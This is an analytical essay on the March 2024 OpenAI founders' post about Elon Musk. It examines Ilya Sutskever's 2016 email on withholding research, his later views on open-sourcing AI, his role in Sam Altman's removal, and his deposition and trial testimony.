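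But nobody in these four exchanges suggested withholding research to stay ahead of competitors. The only reason anyone gave was danger. OpenAI made the same distinction publicly on an early "about" page. It expected to develop formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns, but wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit." Whether a lead over competitors counts as private benefit is arguable, particularly while OpenAI was only a nonprofit. Still, that sentence helps Musk more than anything in the founders' exhibits does.

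OpenAI's other public statements varied a lot. In the launch announcement, which Brockman and Sutskever signed, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents but said only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish". The wording on safety is also uncertain. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Alexander quoted the line five days later without "safely", and OpenAI's page now omits the word too.

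Altman went much further in the Levy interview. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". Three weeks later Sutskever told him and the others nearly the opposite, and the released thread contains no objection from Altman. The public had heard a less qualified promise than the founders were making to each other.

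OpenAI's lawyers returned to these emails at the trial. Savitt told jurors in his opening statement that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 30 April he questioned Musk about the "ongoing conversation" and "Yup", then asked whether Musk's own AI company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its chatbot, Grok. Musk said, "No, but it will."

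Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued in closing that the founding charter required OpenAI to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Savitt had the stronger argument, because the certificate included the words "when applicable". But OpenAI evidently found even that wording inconvenient. KTVU reported from the closing arguments that the company removed the open-source language from its certificate in 2022, and that the reason given was to avoid speeding up competitors. That could reflect concern about a reckless race or about losing business.

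### Reactions to "Yup"

Musk answered the March 2024 post on X, his social network, writing "Change your name" and then "To ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Plans to Move to Dismiss Elon Musk’s Lawsuit*). Griffin (2024), in *OpenAI fight spills out into public as company releases emails*, reported that he posted more jokes like these and did not respond to a request for comment. None of this addressed the email, in which he had accepted a different meaning of the name. It worked better as publicity, because most people would take "open" in the name of a software laboratory to mean open source.

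Other critics focused on the remark about recruitment. Kantrowitz concluded that openness had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source". Gizmodo went further and reported that the word had never meant open source.

The emails from the launch partly support the view that OpenAI's talk of openness was a recruiting pitch, and Musk comes out of them no better than the other founders. On 8 December 2015, while he and Altman were drafting the opening of the announcement, he wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He can hardly complain that the others misled him with a pitch he helped write. But recruitment was not the only motive. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman and Altman that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever's remark explains why he favoured publishing research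 in 2016, but it does not show that all the founders' talk of spreading power was insincere.

The day before the post appeared, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reported an industry dispute about secrecy in which one side asked, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Alexander had made a similar comparison in 2015, when he imagined well-meaning people sending every household instructions for an unstable nuclear bomb. For anyone who finds this comparison persuasive, the date of Sutskever's email is the strongest point in its favor. He gave a safety reason for secrecy when OpenAI was three weeks old and had no investors and nothing to sell, so he can't have invented it later to protect revenue.

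### Sutskever's later views

Sutskever had already said that the email's safety argument was not OpenAI's main reason for keeping GPT-4's design secret. The day after the model's release in March 2023, he told The Verge's James Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

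He explained this more fully at Stanford the next month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said open source prevents the builders of AI from concentrating power in their own hands. He called it "a great thing" for weaker systems but "obviously irresponsible" past some level of capability. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. Asked whether safety or money had led OpenAI to close its models, he said the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason and that the field was in a "competitive phase".

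The basic idea is still the one from 2016, to share while AI is weak and stop as it becomes powerful. But Sutskever's argument no longer relied on a hard takeoff. An AI that could run a biology laboratory on request would be dangerous to publish even if it arrived gradually.

"We were wrong" is an odd thing to say if the founders had always planned to share less. Sutskever may have meant their public promises, or he may have accepted Vincent's description of a change. His comments about competition are harder to reconcile with the March 2024 post, which used his 2016 email to defend OpenAI's secrecy. A year before he co-signed the post, he had said publicly that the reason given in the email did not yet apply.

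Critics of the GPT-4 decision also argued from safety. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that nobody could judge where the model would fail without seeing the training data. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted the business logic but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever granted that wider study would teach people more about the models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. Stephen Downes, commenting on the interview, thought not open-sourcing made "business sense" rather than "safety sense", which is roughly what Sutskever had said about the present. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons to withhold details but did not want individual companies making such decisions.

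By November 2025 Sutskever had his own company, Safe Superintelligence, whose default plan was to build an AI far beyond human ability before releasing anything. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had changed his mind over the past year and now cared more about AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He argued that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful it will be, and that "you've got to be showing the thing" because an essay won't convince them the way a working system would. He expected companies and governments to take safety more seriously once they had seen it. He was less sure about his own company's plans, because staying out of the market spared it from what he called the "rat race".

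Letting people use an AI system does not tell them how to build one, so this was not a return to open source. Sutskever had made the same distinction between the fruits of AI and the science in 2016. His view of the danger had changed more. He now thought several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time, which is closer to what Altman and Musk told Levy in 2015 than to the lone reckless builder in his email. He no longer seemed entirely reassured by the prospect of many AIs. He wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems but said he did not know how to set one.

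## What Sutskever's signature shows

It is unclear who drafted the March 2024 post or why Sutskever signed it. Indirect evidence, from his behavior in the months around the post and his later sworn testimony about Altman, Musk and his own shares in OpenAI, suggests that he wanted OpenAI to survive and agreed with much of what the founders wrote about Musk. There is little sign that he had come to trust Altman.

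### From Altman's removal to Sutskever's departure

Sutskever said in a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did it. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". A forum user posted about thirty pages of the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

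The board's independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. He had therefore recently complained to the board about two of the four people who signed the March 2024 post with him.

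The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and removed Brockman as its chair. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's staff to "feel strongly either way". Within three days he had changed sides. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he threatened to quit unless the board, of which he was still a member, resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He made the threat by signing a letter in which more than 700 employees said they would leave if Altman and Brockman did not return.

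Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. In a published message to staff, Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" toward him. But on 8 December Business Insider reported that Sutskever had become "invisible" at the company, according to Fortune (2023). When someone on X suggested that Sutskever join Tesla, Musk replied, "or xAI." Less than three months later, Musk sued OpenAI but did not name Sutskever as a defendant.

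Gizmodo reported that over the winter Altman refused in several interviews to say whether Sutskever still worked at OpenAI. The post Sutskever co-signed appeared on 5 March 2024. Three days later OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into Altman's removal. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the firm found the board had acted without letting Altman answer its concerns, and that Altman had rejoined the board. WilmerHale had interviewed Sutskever, but when a lawyer later asked him whether the investigation was sound, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge.

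At a press conference that month, Altman said he loved Sutskever and believed Sutskever loved OpenAI. "I hope we work together for the rest of our careers," he added, according to National Post (2024). OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May, ten weeks after the post. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman said Sutskever was leaving to work on something "personally meaningful". Sutskever gave a similar reason in his deposition, saying he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

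### How observers read it

Gizmodo thought Sutskever's was the most notable name on the post and called it "the first sign of life" from him in nearly four months. That was a slight exaggeration, because he had reposted a message from OpenAI on X in December. Metz and Ghaffary called it "a return to public view" and noted that he had voted to remove Altman and then recanted. Neither article explained what the signature meant for his position at the company.

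Others saw nothing unusual in Sutskever's signature. TechCrunch described the post as the work of "the entire OpenAI band", and PC Gamer listed him among the co-founders credited with it.

People following his situation closely still expected him to leave. The Decoder (2024) wrote after the investigation ended that it was still unclear whether he would stay. At about the same time, a forum user estimated in *An OA update* a 90% chance that he would leave or take a clearly smaller role by the end of the year. Analytics India Magazine reported that the internet was full of memes showing him as OpenAI's "hostage". These were jokes about his absence, and nobody offered evidence that OpenAI had pressured him to sign anything. Altman came closest to claiming a reconciliation, but he had an obvious interest in one.

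### What Musk's lawyers asked him

Musk's lawyers had the best opportunity to find out how the post came about. In the deposition, Steven Molo asked Sutskever whether he had discussed "this lawsuit" with Altman, Brockman, or anyone else at OpenAI since it was filed. Sutskever answered no each time.

Molo was asking about the federal case, which Musk filed nearly three months after Sutskever left OpenAI, so Sutskever's answer doesn't show that he had nothing to do with the company's legal defence. The founders wrote the post in answer to the earlier state suit, which Musk withdrew before filing the federal one. Sutskever's answer could be truthful whether he spent a week drafting the post with Altman or approved a finished text that someone else sent him.

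None of the lawyers mentions the post in the pages the forum user transcribed, but those are less than a tenth of a deposition of more than 350 pages. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, including parts of the depositions of Sutskever, Altman and Brockman. News coverage concentrated on Altman's removal and the size of Sutskever's stake. Someone may have asked Sutskever about the post in pages that are still sealed.

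### Why he might have signed

Some possible explanations concern why OpenAI wanted his name on the post, and others concern why he agreed to sign. More than one could be true.

**All the remaining founders signed.** This best explains why OpenAI wanted Sutskever's name. It also explains why Mira Murati did not sign, since she was not a founder, although as chief technology officer she was senior to Schulman and Zaremba. A message asking all five founders to sign would confirm this, but none seems to have become public. Even if OpenAI did have a rule that every remaining founder should sign, Sutskever could presumably have refused, so the rule explains why he was asked better than it explains why he agreed.

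**OpenAI was quoting his email.** The post's whole argument about openness relied on Sutskever's words to Musk, introduced with "As Ilya told Elon". If he had been the only founder not to sign, readers might have wondered whether he stood by the email. But OpenAI clearly did not think it needed a writer's signature to publish an email, since it published messages from Musk, Karpathy and Hassabis, who did not sign. It also quoted nothing by two of the signers, Schulman and Zaremba. The email would be stronger as an explanation for his signature if Sutskever had used the post to say what he had meant in 2016, but he added nothing to the quotation. The email and Musk's attempt to recruit him made his name more useful to OpenAI, though he would probably have been among the signers without either.

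**Sutskever likely agreed with the part of the post about Musk.** He had objected to Musk's terms in writing in 2017, long before a lawsuit could have motivated him to. At the trial on 11 May 2026 he testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, but that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026). He also in effect defended the for-profit arm by saying that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) contrasted this with Musk's complaint about stealing a charity. Sutskever said he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, so the mission had mattered to him before his shares were worth anything.

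He is less likely to have agreed with everything the founders wrote about themselves. They opened the post by saying that they were dedicated to OpenAI's mission and "have pursued it every step of the way". At the trial, Sutskever said Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among those goals, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He could have believed that the company had stayed true to the mission despite its chief executive, but the founders wrote that they themselves had.

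He might also have changed his mind about Altman between the memo and the post. In the deposition, he conceded to OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy that much of the memo was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But when Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of one of the episodes, he said no. He admitted that he had been careless with evidence, but he did not withdraw the accusation.

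Sutskever also did not share the post on X, which is informative. His message announcing his departure in May was his first post there since December, National Post reported. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he endorsed OpenAI's leaders in that message. But people often say kind things about colleagues when they leave, so it would be a mistake to read much into the endorsement.

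**Sutskever had a great deal of money at stake.** In November 2023 his vested (fully owned) shares were worth about $4 billion, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*. The figure comes from texts that Altman, OpenAI's chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella exchanged while working out what it would take for Microsoft to hire OpenAI's staff. Sutskever testified at the trial that the stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) ranked him among the company's largest individual shareholders.

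Sutskever resisted giving these figures. In the first deposition he confirmed that he still held shares, but his lawyer told him not to disclose their value. Musk's lawyers argued that Sutskever could lose money if Musk won and that this might bias his testimony. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered him to sit for a second deposition about the stake and to hand over the memo on Brockman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reported that Sutskever called the order "clearly erroneous" and an invasion of his financial privacy, and that Musk's side tried unsuccessfully to have him held in contempt. People have ordinary reasons to keep a $5 billion fortune private, so his resistance is weak evidence about why he signed.

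The state suit also threatened the value of his shares, since Musk wanted the court to stop OpenAI from benefiting Microsoft. So Sutskever had a clear financial reason to want OpenAI to win, but it is much harder to show that he acted on it. He had roughly the same amount at stake in November 2023, when he voted to remove the chief executive whom investors trusted. He testified that on the Saturday after the vote he was not worried about losing his equity. That testimony is convenient for him, but his vote makes it more believable.

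His testimony also did OpenAI some harm. He repeated his accusations against Altman in front of the jury, in a trial where Musk wanted Altman removed. He could hardly have denied writing a memo that Musk's lawyers already had, but he also said that Altman's conduct was bad for any grand goal. He testified this way even though, when Molo asked whether OpenAI was paying his legal fees, he said, "I think that's probably the case." He had not received a bill and could not think who else would be paying.

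There is no evidence for the related suspicion that OpenAI's exit agreements influenced Sutskever, either when he signed the post in March or in what he wrote in May. Fortune (2024) reported that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had promised not to criticise the company only to avoid losing his vested equity, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity rather than accept such terms. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The terms applied to people who were leaving, so they could conceivably have affected what Sutskever wrote in May, but they are a poor explanation for a post he signed while still employed.

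In early March 2024, Sutskever had lost his board seat, his future at OpenAI was unsettled, and the company had not yet published the findings on Sam Altman's removal, which Sutskever had helped bring about. Refusing to sign would have looked like a second revolt. This may well have influenced his decision, but that is a guess from the circumstances.

### The letter and the post

Sutskever had already signed one document in support of Altman, the staff letter of November 2023. He testified that he had changed sides because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

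His deposition offers good support for this explanation. He recalled a meeting during the crisis where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, answered that its destruction could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. The same weekend, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which the rival laboratory Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", although it would have kept Altman out.

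The letter was a much bigger step than the post. By signing it, Sutskever publicly reversed his own vote and threatened to resign, and his name came close behind Murati's at the top, as Fortune (2024) noted. The same article quoted Altman as saying that mass resignations "would have torched everyone's equity". The post required no reversal or threat. In it, he joined four colleagues in describing events from 2015 to 2018, some of which he had described in much the same way at the time.

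The danger to OpenAI was also smaller in March. In November nearly the whole staff was about to leave, whereas the state suit was a weak contract claim that might have taken years to resolve. So the wish to save OpenAI explains the letter better than the post. Still, the letter shows that Sutskever was willing, for the company's sake, to sign something that helped Altman soon after calling him a liar. The March signature therefore isn't proof that the two had made up, unless there is a reason to read more into it than into the November one.

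Near the end of the deposition, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to reach that position, and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". Someone who thinks this way could take OpenAI's side against Musk without much faith in Altman. But Sutskever was describing his view "right now", a year and a half after the post, and he may have reasoned differently when he signed.
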